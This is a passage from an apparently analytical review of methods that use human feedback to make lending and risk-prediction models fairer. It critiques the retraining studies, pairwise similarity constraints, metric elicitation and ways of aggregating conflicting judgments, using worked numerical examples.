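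These figures are averages over all the retraining steps, so they do not describe the models that participants ended up with. The researchers used averages because the measures rose and fell sharply as each mark entered the training data. Suppose a participant's first four marks lead to ratios of 0.70, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.84. The reported figure would be 0.77, although the latest model has a ratio of 0.84. Averaging makes the trend easier to see but hides how unstable the models were. A bank would have to use one particular model, and one more mark might have changed its fairness considerably.

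### Retraining while people watch

Taka and colleagues suspected that participants in study 1 had answered without knowing how their answers affected the model, so in study 2 they showed people how each answer changed the model's accuracy and two of its fairness measures.

The researchers then pooled everyone's feedback in a global model, as before. They also added the simpler test of counterfactual fairness, on which the best score is 1.

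| Measure | Original | Global, unfair marks | Global, marks and weights | Personalised, unfair marks | Personalised, marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% | – | – |
| Demographic parity ratio, gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Demographic parity ratio, marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Demographic parity ratio, age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
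| Average odds difference, gender | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Average odds difference, marital status | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Average odds difference, age | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Counterfactual fairness, gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual fairness, marital status | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Counterfactual fairness, age | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

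The global model with marks and weights had the worst results. Its ratio for age fell from 0.68 to 0.53. If the most accepted age group had an acceptance rate of 80%, the rate for the least accepted group would have dropped from about 54% to 42%. The ratio for gender fell from 0.85 to 0.78, below the 0.8 limit. Accuracy also fell by almost two percentage points.

With marks alone, the damage was smaller, and the ratio for marital status improved from 0.71 to 0.75, similar to the rise from 0.65 to 0.68 in study 1. Marital status is the only feature for which pooled unfair marks improved both the ratio and the average odds difference in both studies.

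The results for age are striking because many participants wanted the model to rely less on it. Taka and colleagues report that 44 of the 66 participants suggested changing the weight of age, lowering it by 1.5% on average. But the 27 participants who changed the weight of property ownership raised it by an average of 120%. If older applicants own property more often, relying more on property would widen the gap between age groups even if age counted less. This is only a possible explanation, because the sliders may have had no effect on the XGBoost model.

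### Why pooling undid an improvement

In the personalised models, the average odds difference for age improved from 0.34 to 0.32, and most participants contributed to the improvement. In the global models, it worsened to 0.39 or 0.42. Both kinds of model used the same people's feedback, so the deterioration came from pooling it.

One likely cause is that many participants judged the same applicants, because the applications appeared in a fixed order. Suppose participants made 400 marks, 40 of them about one applicant. If all the feedback together counted as much as the 10,000 original cases, that applicant would count as much as 1,000 of those cases. A few applicants near the top of the list could therefore shape how the model treats a whole age group.

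Another possible cause is that participants were correcting different models. After the first answer, each person saw decisions by their own retrained model, and some later marks may have corrected side effects of earlier ones. A correction that made sense for a participant's own model may not have suited the global one. The two fairness measures on the screen described only the participant's own model, so participants could not see that the pooled result was getting worse.

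In Taka and colleagues' experiments, feedback changed the demographic parity ratio less, on average, in personalised models than in global ones. In study 2, marks and weights lowered the ratio for age by 23% in the global model and by 5.6% in the average personalised model. These averages contradict their suggestion that repeated cases make the effects of feedback much stronger in personalised models. Some individual models may still have changed more than the global one, because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

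In the personalised results for age, two measures also moved in opposite directions, with the ratio worsening and the average odds difference improving. A lower overall acceptance rate could explain this. If a model accepts 74% of one age group and 50% of another, the ratio is 0.68. Lowering both rates by 8 percentage points, to 66% and 42%, reduces the ratio to 0.64 but leaves the gap unchanged. Taka and colleagues do not report acceptance rates, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

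### How well the conclusion fits the tables

Taka and colleagues conclude that "marking up unfair instances and providing weight feedback seems to work", and write that the methods improved the average odds difference and counterfactual fairness in study 2. Each metric has twelve results, one for each feature in each of the four retrained versions. The average odds difference improved in six of the twelve, but in only two of the six for the global models. Counterfactual fairness improved in eight, by no more than 0.02. The demographic parity ratio, which participants could see on the screen, improved in two, and one of those gains was 0.04%.

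Some of the paper's summaries make the results look better than they are. The paper describes the changes for gender as small enough that the model still counts as fair, with a ratio above 0.8. This is true of the model retrained on marks alone, but the model retrained on marks and weights had a ratio of 0.78. The paper also gives an average improvement of 2.77% for marital status in the global models, but this average covers only the five results that improved. Including the sixth, a fall in the demographic parity ratio, reduces it to 1.8%.

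The participants' own views of fairness are a better argument for the paper's conclusion. Before the task, 31 of the 66 participants said that people should receive the same treatment whether or not the law protects them, which is close to counterfactual fairness. Another 25 chose the statement that protected groups should not suffer disproportionate disadvantages, and nine chose similar treatment for similar people. If nearly half of the participants cared most about equal treatment, a lower demographic parity ratio doesn't prove that their feedback failed.

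But this argument needs evidence that participants considered the new models fairer. Taka and colleagues asked participants how much their feedback had affected the system's fairness, but the paper does not report the answers. It does report that participants' trust in the system averaged 3.0 on a seven-point scale. The gains in counterfactual fairness are consistent with what participants said they wanted, but are too small to show that the method delivered it.

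### No repeated runs or confidence intervals

Neither research team reports confidence intervals for the global results or repeats the retraining to see how much the results vary. This matters because retraining can change a model's fairness even without feedback. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that when a developer trained the same kind of model repeatedly, the gap in acceptance rates varied substantially between runs, even when the training method penalised such gaps.

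Randomness is a particular problem for the results with feature weights. If the sliders had any effect, it came through random sampling of features, so another draw would give a different model. If they had no effect, something else must explain the fall in the ratio for age from 0.68 to 0.53.

Study 2's sample of 1,000 test applicants adds further uncertainty. Suppose the most and least accepted age groups had 150 members each, with acceptance rates of 74% and 50%. The ratio of these rates would be 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.56 to 0.82. Comparing two models on the same applicants gives a more precise estimate of the change than this interval suggests, but a few decisions can still account for a small change. For example, if the less accepted gender had 350 members and the other had an acceptance rate of 70%, refusing five more applicants from the less accepted gender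 would lower the ratio from 0.85 to 0.83.

Study 1 had up to 30,000 test applicants, so its results depend less on which applicants were chosen. Its main uncertainty is how much the retrained model itself would vary. The disagreement between the 2023 and 2024 analyses suggests that this variation could be as large as the reported gains.

None of the three studies included a control in which the model was retrained with as many randomly chosen marks as participants had made. If random marks changed the fairness measures as much as participants' marks did, the researchers could not attribute the changes to people's judgments.

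### Why the second study did worse

Results were worse in study 2, even though seeing the effect of feedback should have helped participants. The two studies differed in many ways, and no single difference can be tested with the published results.

The original models' ratios may explain part of the difference between the studies' results. Both studies used the Home Credit data, but the original ratio for age was 0.46 in study 1 and 0.68 in study 2, and the ratio for gender was 0.76 in study 1 and 0.85 in study 2. The second model therefore had less room to improve. Its higher ratios may also have been partly luck, because study 2 used much smaller training and test sets. If so, almost any retraining would have moved the ratios back towards more typical values. Retraining the model several times without feedback would show whether this happened.

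The two studies may also have treated marked cases differently. In study 1, the researchers reversed the model's predictions. If they reversed the recorded outcomes in study 2, then wherever the outcome differed from the prediction, the new label matched the prediction the participant had objected to. This could have seriously damaged the retraining, and the researchers could check their code to see which method they used.

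The different buttons are a weaker explanation. Participants in study 2 could not mark decisions as fair, but using only unfair marks gave the best results in study 1. Differences between the participants are also unlikely to explain much. Taka and colleagues excluded people with a background in AI from study 1 but not from study 2, and there is no evidence that such people's feedback worsens fairness measures.

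The live display may have helped participants make the model fairer across age groups. In study 1, the 23 participants who changed the weight of age raised it by 63% on average. In study 2, where the screen showed a large gap between age groups, the average change was a small reduction, and the average odds difference for age improved in most personalised models. However, only 36 participants said they had used the demographic parity ratio to check fairness, and 29 the average odds difference, while 39 said they had used the graphs of acceptances and refusals for each feature value. An experiment could isolate the display's effect by randomly assigning people to see or not see the measures, with the same model and applications.

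Taka and colleagues have published their data and code, so without recruiting new participants, other researchers could repeat the retraining with different random draws, compare it with retraining on random marks, and measure acceptance rates. Prolific's website lists seven citations of the paper, but no replication or re-analysis of the data seems to have been published yet.

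## Retraining from comparisons between people or between models

People who mark a refusal as unfair may have any of several complaints, but asking them to compare two applicants isolates one complaint, that a similar person was treated better. Developers can turn these comparisons into pairwise constraints on the retrained model. They can also ask people to choose between two whole models, then infer from the choices how much accuracy people would give up for smaller gaps between groups.

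### Who decides which people are similar

The principle that similar people should receive similar treatment became a mathematical condition in the work of Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They assume a measure d that gives the distance between any two people for a particular task, from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant respect to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. A model gives each person a chance of acceptance, and two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between them:

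|P(accept x) − P(accept y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the model accepts one with a probability of 0.80, it must accept the other with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90. Within these limits, the lender can choose whichever model suits it best. A model that gives everybody the same chance always meets these limits, so at least one suitable model exists.

Requiring equal acceptance rates does not protect applicants in this way. A lender could meet a group target by accepting the least creditworthy members of a disadvantaged group and refusing the others. The condition above would stop it from refusing a strong applicant from that group while accepting a similar one from another.

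But somebody has to supply d. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public. They also call getting access to such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their approach. Few people could say whether two applicants with different jobs and credit histories are 0.1 or 0.2 apart. Choosing the number also requires an ethical judgment, for instance about whether three years spent caring for a child make an applicant less similar to someone who worked throughout.

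### Four answers about two people

Jung and colleagues do without the number. They show people two individuals, A and B, and offer four answers.

| Answer | Condition on the model |
|---|---|
| A and B should receive the same treatment | P(accept A) = P(accept B) |
| A should do at least as well as B | P(accept A) ≥ P(accept B) |
| B should do at least as well as A | P(accept B) ≥ P(accept A) |
| The model may treat them differently | None |

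The second and third answers have no counterpart in the condition of Dwork and colleagues, which limits how differently two people may be treated but doesn't specify which of them should be treated better. The answers can also be inconsistent. Someone may want A and B treated alike, and B and C treated alike, but accept a difference between A and C, and two people may give contradictory answers.

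The answers can't be used to tell whether A or B deserves a loan. Jung and colleagues illustrate this limit with a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who said that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly during a campus protest. They hit him without provocation, but they were hitting everyone else too. The method can correct only this comparative kind of unfairness, so it can't detect that a model is wrongly refusing everybody.

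### Two tolerances and one worked pair

Satisfying every constraint exactly could make a model useless, so Jung and colleagues add two tolerances. Write i and j for two people where someone thinks j should do at least as well as i. The training program then looks for the model with the fewest errors that meets these conditions:

P(accept i) − P(accept j) ≤ γ + αᵢⱼ for every such pair

(1/m) Σ wᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ ≤ η

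The first tolerance, γ, is a gap that the model may leave between any two people. Anything beyond it is an excess violation, α. The second tolerance, η, limits the average excess over the m comparisons, with each excess weighted by w, the share of people who want that constraint.

Suppose the model accepts i with probability 0.8 and j with probability 0.5. The gap is 0.3, so with γ = 0.1 the excess violation is 0.2. If 60% of the panel want j to do at least as well as i, the pair contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the other nine comparisons have no violation, the average over all ten is 0.012. A developer could keep this model if η were 0.02 but would have to retrain it if η were 0.01. At η = 0, no pair's gap may exceed γ, even if only one person in a hundred asked for the constraint.

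The method produces a collection of models, and the lender draws one at random for each decision, so the probabilities describe an actual lottery. Two applicants who both have a 65% chance would still receive opposite decisions almost half the time if the lender drew separately for each.

Some randomness is hard to avoid. If 100 applicants are ranked from strongest to weakest, each similar to the next, a model that gives definite decisions must accept one applicant and refuse a similar one, unless it accepts or refuses everyone. A model that uses probabilities can instead lower the chance of acceptance by 0.01 from one applicant to the next. The four answers do not cover whether a refused applicant would consider a lottery fair.

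### Finding the model

Jung and colleagues treat the search as a game between a learner, which chooses a model, and an auditor, which sets a penalty for violating each constraint. In every round, the auditor raises the penalties for the constraints that the last model violated. The learner then trains a model that minimizes the sum of errors and penalties. The result is the average of the models from all rounds.

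The learner can use an ordinary training program because the constraint weights become penalties on individual cases. With 1,000 applicants, each wrong decision adds a penalty of 0.001. Suppose applicant i would repay, applicant j would default, and the constraint between them has a weight of 0.002. Accepting i then adds 0.002 to the total penalty, and accepting j subtracts 0.002 from it.

| Applicant | Cost of accepting | Cost of refusing |
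|---|---|---|
| i, who would repay | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| j, who would default | 0.001 − 0.002 = −0.001 | 0 |

At this penalty, refusing i and accepting j gives the lower total loss, although the repayment records favor the opposite decision. At any penalty below 0.001, the decision favored by the records has the lower loss. A real model applies one rule to everybody, but the penalties still move it toward refusing i and accepting j. Averaging over the rounds then brings the two probabilities closer together.

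The table also shows that the penalty can hurt i as readily as it helps j, because refusing both applicants would also satisfy the constraint. A panel member who wants j to get a loan cannot express that with these four answers, and retraining may instead lead the model to refuse i as well.

Jung and colleagues prove that the search ends close to the best possible model. If C is the highest total price the auditor may charge under each of the two conditions, n the number of cases and ν the desired precision, the number of rounds is

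T = ((2C√(ln n) + C)/ν)²

The error is then at most 2ν above the minimum, and the model exceeds the tolerances by at most (1 + 2ν)/C. For the 5,829 cases in the study, C = 50 and ν = 0.01 would limit the excess error to two percentage points and the excess violation to about 0.02. With these values, the formula requires more than a billion rounds, but in the experiments the search consistently converged fast, in one typical case within 1,000 rounds. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best model in each round, which practical training programs cannot guarantee.

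A second proof shows that, with enough cases and enough random comparisons, the average violation among new people from the same population will be close to the average in training. This result does not protect any particular person, since a low average can include a few large violations. It also does not apply if next year's applicants differ from this year's.

### Forty-three students and the COMPAS data

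Jung and colleagues tested the method with 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and severity of the charge, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. They said only whether the model should treat the two defendants equally, so the study did not test answers that put one person ahead of the other. Together they imposed 1,432 constraints, an average of 33 each.

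For each student, the researchers set η to zero and trained a series of models, tightening γ from 1, which allows any gap, to 0, which requires identical predictions for every chosen pair. Plotting the error against γ shows how much accuracy the model loses as it is held more strictly to a student's view of fairness. Without constraints, the model was wrong about 32% of defendants, and with them, the highest error was 50%. Some students' curves were almost straight lines, so every step towards equal treatment reduced accuracy. For others, the gaps shrank a great deal before the error rose much.

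The 50% error rate is odd. Of these defendants, 46% reoffended, so a model that predicts that nobody will reoffend is wrong 46% of the time. That model is permitted because it treats every pair equally, so a search for the most accurate permitted model should never end with an error rate above 46%. Either Jung and colleagues rounded the figure, or the practical version of their algorithm missed better solutions.

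At γ = 0.3, students who imposed more constraints tended to get models with higher error. The correlation was 0.69, which accounts for about half of the variation. Among students with about 16 constraints each, the error still varied by almost eight percentage points. The number of constrained pairs in which only one defendant reoffended predicted the error less well, with a correlation of 0.49, even though any definite prediction that treats such a pair equally is wrong about one of them. Perhaps a few constraints between defendants with very different records add most of the error, because they keep the model from using a helpful feature, such as previous convictions, for any defendant.

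Jung and colleagues then pooled all the constraints, set γ to 0 and gradually relaxed η. The model regained its full accuracy once the average violation reached about 0.25. They infer that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the loss of accuracy. This follows if the model makes yes-or-no predictions, because each pair's violation is then either 0 or 1. If it predicts probabilities instead, moderate gaps on many pairs could produce the same average.

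Much of the agreement on the other three quarters would have occurred by chance, because a model that labels 40% of defendants high-risk gives the same label to 52% of random pairs. The accurate model satisfied three quarters of the students' constraints, compared with the roughly half it would have satisfied if the pairs had been random.

Enforcing the constraints more strictly also tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between white and African-American defendants, but this link was much weaker for other groups. All these results come from the training cases. Jung and colleagues stress that the students had no stake in COMPAS and offer the study as a template for asking people who do, such as prison inmates. They do not report whether the students found the retrained models fairer.

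### Fairness graphs

A developer can also use comparisons to change the data before training. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, draw a fairness graph, in which a link joins two people who deserve the same treatment. They then replace each person's features with new coordinates, z, chosen to make this total as small as possible:

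(1 − s) Σ Rᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + s Σ Fᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

R is large for people with similar records, so the first sum keeps them close together. F is 1 for linked pairs and 0 for all others, so the second sum pulls linked people towards each other. The setting s, between 0 and 1, controls the balance between the two sums, and an extra condition prevents the program from putting everybody in the same place. An ordinary model then trains on the new coordinates. New applicants need no links because the program can calculate their coordinates from their features. Unlike the constraints of Jung and colleagues, the graph does not limit how differently the model may treat a linked pair.

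Some comparisons are too hard for people to make. Lahoti and colleagues give the example of a recruiter comparing a machine learning researcher with a programming language researcher, whose field produces fewer citations. They suggest ranking people within each group and linking those at the same level, such as the top tenth of each. This avoids the comparison by assuming that the groups are equally deserving overall. A model that treats linked people alike will then accept similar shares of both groups, regardless of how people judge the individuals.

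This matters for their result on the COMPAS data, where the method achieved nearly equal rates of positive predictions for African-American and other defendants. The links came from rankings within each group, so the graph itself favoured equal rates. The rankings were also based on the COMPAS tool's own risk scores, not on human judgments.

The second test, which predicted whether US communities were violent, did use human opinions. The links came from residents' star ratings of local crime and safety on a review website, which covered about 1,500 of the 2,000 communities. Residents rated places rather than comparing individuals. Lahoti and colleagues also warn that people tend to see their own neighbourhood as safe.

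The new coordinates made the model treat linked communities alike more often than competing methods did, even though those methods used the same ratings as additional features. Accuracy fell because the ratings often disagreed with the crime records. Using 30% to 40% of the ratings produced nearly the full effect. With a tenth of them, the model treated linked communities alike 59% of the time in the test data, compared with 68% with all of them.

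### Learning a measure of similarity

Other researchers have tried to recover the missing measure d itself. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, replaces most of the numerical questions with easier ones, such as whether applicant A is more like B or more like C. The method starts from one reference person, r. The answers rank everyone else by distance from r, and a few numerical questions then attach distances to positions in the ranking. The estimated distance between any two people is

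d′(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|

If x is 0.3 from r and y is 0.7 from r, they must be at least 0.4 apart, so 0.4 is the estimated distance. The estimate never exceeds the true distance, so a model that meets the fairness requirement under the estimate also meets it under the true measure. But the estimate can make the requirement far too strict. Two applicants who are both 0.5 from r get an estimated distance of 0 and must receive identical treatment, even if they have nothing else in common. Adding more reference people reduces this problem.

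Each comparison is easy to make, but ranking 1,000 people by comparisons alone takes about 8,500 answers. At ten seconds each, that is almost 24 hours of work for one reference person. Researchers can reduce the number by letting a program choose the most informative pairs. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022) did this with judgments about whether two texts deserve the same treatment, collecting one answer per pair and asking again about pairs whose first label was probably wrong.

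Ilvento also assumes a "human fairness arbiter" who has no explicit biases, knows the field, answers consistently and never changes her mind. If there were several arbiters, they would have to agree on everything. A relaxed version of this assumption allows small errors and lets the arbiter call two distances too close to judge. The paper is theoretical and includes no test with people.

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, did use people's answers. They kept the answers of 20 people who had served on US juries, each of whom had rated 200 defendants on a five-point scale for how likely they were to commit another crime within two years. The researchers chose ratings over comparisons because organisations already hold many ratings of this kind. They fitted several measures of similarity between defendants using the ratings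 of 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60, repeating this ten times.

The learned measures predicted the ratings only slightly better than Euclidean distance, which treats every feature as equally important. They were clearly better at identifying which of two defendants had a rating closer to that of a third. When the researchers repeated this second test with the COMPAS tool's scores instead of human ratings, the best learned measure got 29% to 38% of the comparisons wrong, against 31% to 40% for Euclidean distance. The difference was never more than five percentage points, though Wang and colleagues call it a large margin.

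A bigger problem is that the participants rated risk, not fairness. They also earned a bonus when their bail decisions matched what the defendant later did, which rewarded accurate prediction. A rater may think two defendants with the same risk rating deserve different treatment, and the participants' bail decisions varied widely at the same rating. Of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, some participants granted bail to none and one granted it to 76.5%.

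### Comparisons that change no decision

Two papers from 2026 again use pairwise judgments. *Comparative Separation* (2026) uses them as test data and proves that its criterion is equivalent to equalised odds for yes-or-no decisions. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked people who is similar and how large a gap they would accept.

Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from the COMPAS data. Their agreement was 0.55 for the African-American pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are far from the unanimity that Ilvento's main results assume. Shah took the majority answer for each pair and fitted a measure of similarity for each population.

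Next, 60 people from Prolific, 30 Black and 30 white, each judged 200 pairs of defendants that these measures classed as similar. For each pair, they saw two risk scores between 0 and 1 and said whether the difference was acceptable. The gap that the median respondent accepted about half the time was 0.039 in the Black panel and 0.063 in the white panel. With a second way of summarising the answers, the difference between the panels could be due to chance. Each panel also judged only defendants of its own race, so a real difference could come from the respondents or from the cases.

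Shah then trained models with these tolerances and compared them with one trained with a looser tolerance of 0.10. Brier loss is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, and a model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 has a Brier loss of 0.25.

| Model | Similar pairs that exceed people's tolerances | Accuracy | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a tolerance of 0.10 | 22.1% | 68.1% | 0.211 |
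| Trained with people's tolerances | 3.4% | 67.2% | 0.218 |
| First model with compressed scores | 0% | 68.1% | 0.244 |

Retraining removed most of the violations and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But this may mean little, because the compressed model in the last row has no violations and makes exactly the same decisions as before. Compression moves every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5. If two defendants have scores of 0.70 and 0.45, their scores become 0.52 and 0.495, and the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.025, which is within the tolerance. Both decisions stay the same because each score remains on the same side of the 0.5 threshold.

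A developer who uses a threshold should therefore apply the constraints to decisions or acceptance probabilities, as Jung and colleagues do, and count how many decisions change. Shah recommends reporting predictive loss alongside violations. This would also reveal the compression, because the compressed scores are nearly useless as estimates of risk.

The retrained model in the middle row doesn't quite meet the standard people expressed, either. For training, Shah replaced two of the features behind the similarity measures, sex and the severity of the charge, with COMPAS risk scores, so the measures no longer represented the annotators' judgments. All comparisons were also within one population, and Shah notes that such constraints would permit a model that gives everybody in one community a score of 0 and everybody in another a score of 1.

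Constraints can also reach further than the people who set them intended. Take four applicants with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and suppose people accept a gap of 0.05 between each applicant and the next. Nobody compared the first with the last, but their scores can now differ by no more than 0.15. Shah's formula for the smallest possible correction is half the largest excess:

½ × (0.6 − 0.15) = 0.225

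The first and last scores must each move by 0.225, three times as far as any single constraint would require. A developer could show participants such implied constraints and ask whether they still agree.

### Choosing between models

Metric elicitation moves the comparison from people to models. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, assume that a person judges any model by a hidden formula and try to recover it from choices between two models. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, the formula is

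Cost = (1 − λ) × (a₁ × false negative rate + a₂ × false positive rate) + λ × (b₁ × gap in false negative rates + b₂ × gap in false positive rates)

The weights a measure how bad each kind of error is, the weights b measure how bad each gap between groups is, and λ measures how much fairness matters compared with accuracy. If b₂ is zero, the fairness part is the equal opportunity difference, because the gap in false negative rates is the same as the gap in true positive rates.

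Suppose model P has an error cost of 0.20 and a fairness cost of 0.10, and model Q has an error cost of 0.23 and a fairness cost of 0.02. Someone with this formula prefers Q only if

0.23(1 − λ) + 0.02λ < 0.20(1 − λ) + 0.10λ

which means λ > 0.27. One choice therefore shows on which side of 0.27 the person's λ lies. The next pair of models splits the remaining range, and ten such halvings are enough to find λ to within 0.001. The full procedure has three stages:

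1. To find the weights of the errors, the program shows pairs of models that have the same error rates in both groups. There are no gaps, so only a affects the choice.
2. To find the weights of the gaps, it gives one group a model that accepts everyone or refuses everyone and varies the error rates of the other group.
3. To find λ, it gives one group random decisions, varies the error rates of the other, and narrows the range as above.

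The developer can then train a model to minimise the recovered formula, or use the formula to rank existing models.

The second stage simplifies the mathematics but would be strange for participants, who have to choose between two models that both refuse every member of one group and might reject both. The procedure is also long. Its query formula gives about 550 choices for two groups at the precision used in the paper's experiments, and about 250 at a precision fifty times coarser.

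The method also relies on consistent answers. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for mistakes only when the two models' costs are almost equal. But a tired participant may get an easy choice wrong, and a simple binary search never returns to the half it has discarded. If someone whose λ is 0.40 mistakenly chooses P in the example, the search will stay below 0.27 however carefully they answer afterwards. Repeating early questions would catch some of these mistakes. A person might also have no stable formula, or might consider a small gap harmless and a large one intolerable, which a weighted sum cannot express.

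Hiranandani and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated people who followed the formula exactly. The procedure closely recovered their weights and ranked real models almost exactly as their preferences would. This confirms that the mathematics works, but it doesn't show that real people have preferences that follow the formula.

### Metric elicitation with real people

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to try metric elicitation with people, in a simpler version without groups. Ten graduates in their twenties compared models for diagnosing breast cancer, using flow charts and bar charts of correct and wrong results per 100 patients. A five-round binary search, with four choices per round, estimated how much each participant valued detecting a cancer compared with correctly clearing a healthy patient.

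The weight on detecting cancer ranged from 0.64 to 0.97, so one participant considered a missed cancer about twice as bad as a false alarm and two considered it 31 times as bad. These weights determine the threshold for flagging a patient. Someone who puts a weight of 0.859 on detecting cancer and 0.141 on avoiding false alarms wants the model to flag every patient whose chance of cancer is above 14.1%.

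The researchers then showed each of the ten participants 15 random pairs of models. For nine of them, the recovered formula predicted at least 87% of their choices. All the participants knew that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with confidence how much worse, which supports asking people for choices instead of numbers. However, Ali and colleagues had no baseline, and a much simpler rule, such as always choosing the model that misses fewer cancers, might have predicted many of the same choices.

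Studies in this line of work have not yet tested with people whether the method works for fairness as well as error costs. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) extends the method to considerations beyond correct and wrong predictions, but tests it on synthetic data and leaves real data to future work.

A September 2026 study, *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked people about the trade-off more directly by having them choose among four combinations of bias and inaccuracy for decisions about prison, mortgages, insurance and jobs. Participants significantly preferred "High bias; No Inaccuracy" in the first three scenarios but had no clear favourite for jobs.

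If we treat these choices as metric elicitation, they imply a low λ, and a developer who trained on them would largely ignore gaps between groups. That interpretation is risky because of how the options were worded. No real model has "no inaccuracy", and participants may have reasoned that perfectly accurate decisions cannot be unfair, even if the model is labeled as biased. Asking people to choose between two models with realistic error rates for each group would show whether they still put accuracy first when the more accurate model also makes mistakes. People may not all make the same choice, since *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) found clusters of participants who preferred different measures for the same job-matching system.

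## Combining judgments that conflict

Suppose a model rejects a loan application and five people review the decision. Three call the rejection unfair and two call it fair. A developer who pools their answers adds the application to the training data five times, three times with the label "accept" and twice with the label "reject". If p is the model's predicted chance of acceptance, the usual training penalty for these five copies is

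Penalty = −3 ln p − 2 ln(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest at p = 3/5, so training pulls the model towards a 60% chance of acceptance, which none of the five people asked for. The decision then depends on the lender's threshold, which nobody asked the five people about. At 0.5 the lender accepts the application, as the three objectors wanted, but at 0.7 it refuses, as the other two wanted.

A score of 0.60 can mean that people disagree about an applicant or that everybody considers the applicant borderline. A lender could pass such cases to its staff, but the score alone wouldn't show which applicants people disagreed about. Taka and colleagues acknowledge that adding up feedback in this way "blends" people's ideas of fairness, and leave open how to combine ideas that conflict.

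Retraining can also leave out the two people who approve of the rejection. In the second loan study, if someone viewed a decision but didn't mark it, the system recorded it as "checked" and retraining didn't use it. If both approvers leave the rejection unmarked, only the three objections count, and the penalty is lowest at p = 1, as if everyone had wanted the applicant accepted.

### Six ways to combine feedback

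| Method | What the developer does | In its favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Puts everyone's marks into one training set | Works even if each person judged only a few cases | People who mark more cases can count for more |
| Averaging | Takes the mean of people's feature weights | Gives one model that is easy to inspect | A minority gets less than its share |
| Weighting by group | Multiplies each group's marks or votes | Can correct an unbalanced sample or reflect who has most at stake | Somebody has to choose the groups and the weights |
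| Personal models | Trains a separate model for each person | Keeps disagreement visible | A lender can give each applicant only one answer |
| Voting | Lets personal models vote on each new case | Everyone has a say on every case | The same majority can win every time |
| Negotiation | Asks people to agree through discussion | People can change their minds or find a new solution | It takes time, and confident speakers can dominate |

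A personal model can predict how its owner would judge applicants the owner never saw, so a lender can decide each application by a majority vote of the models. But majority votes can contradict each other. Suppose three people think a loan requires both a sufficient income and a secure job. The first believes an applicant has both, the second believes the applicant has only the income, and the third believes the applicant has only the job. Two of the three consider the income sufficient and two consider the job secure, yet two would refuse the loan.

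In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such contradictions when combining comments from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Their program turns the comments into logical statements, gives each a weight, and looks for the verdict that satisfies as much of the total weight as possible. The result differed from the most popular verdict in 62% of cases, and independent human evaluators agreed with the program 86% of the time. Using this method for loan feedback would require people to give reasons as well as marks. Those reasons would still need checking, because a consistent set of reasons can be prejudiced.

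### Why averaging weakens a minority

*Moral Machine* is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used the site's data to learn models of people's individual preferences and combine them. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined what happens when a developer combines such models by averaging their feature weights.

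They assume two groups whose members agree among themselves. The difference between the groups' weights is an angle, φ, which is 0° if they want the same thing and 180° if they want the opposite. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the average lies at an angle ψ from the majority's position, where

tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

The minority wins a share ψ/φ of the disputed cases, provided that cases vary equally in every direction. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

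| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority loses most when the disagreement is greatest, even when everyone answers honestly. Exaggeration makes things worse. Suppose the majority of 70% cares only about income and the minority only about years in the current job. Honest answers give average weights of 0.7 for income and 0.3 for years in the job. If the majority instead reports 0.90 for income and −0.43 for years in the job, the average weight for years in the job is 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or about zero, so the minority's concern has almost no effect. The minority can exaggerate in return, and sometimes neither side settles on an answer. But Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever a stable outcome exists, in which neither group could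 do better by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

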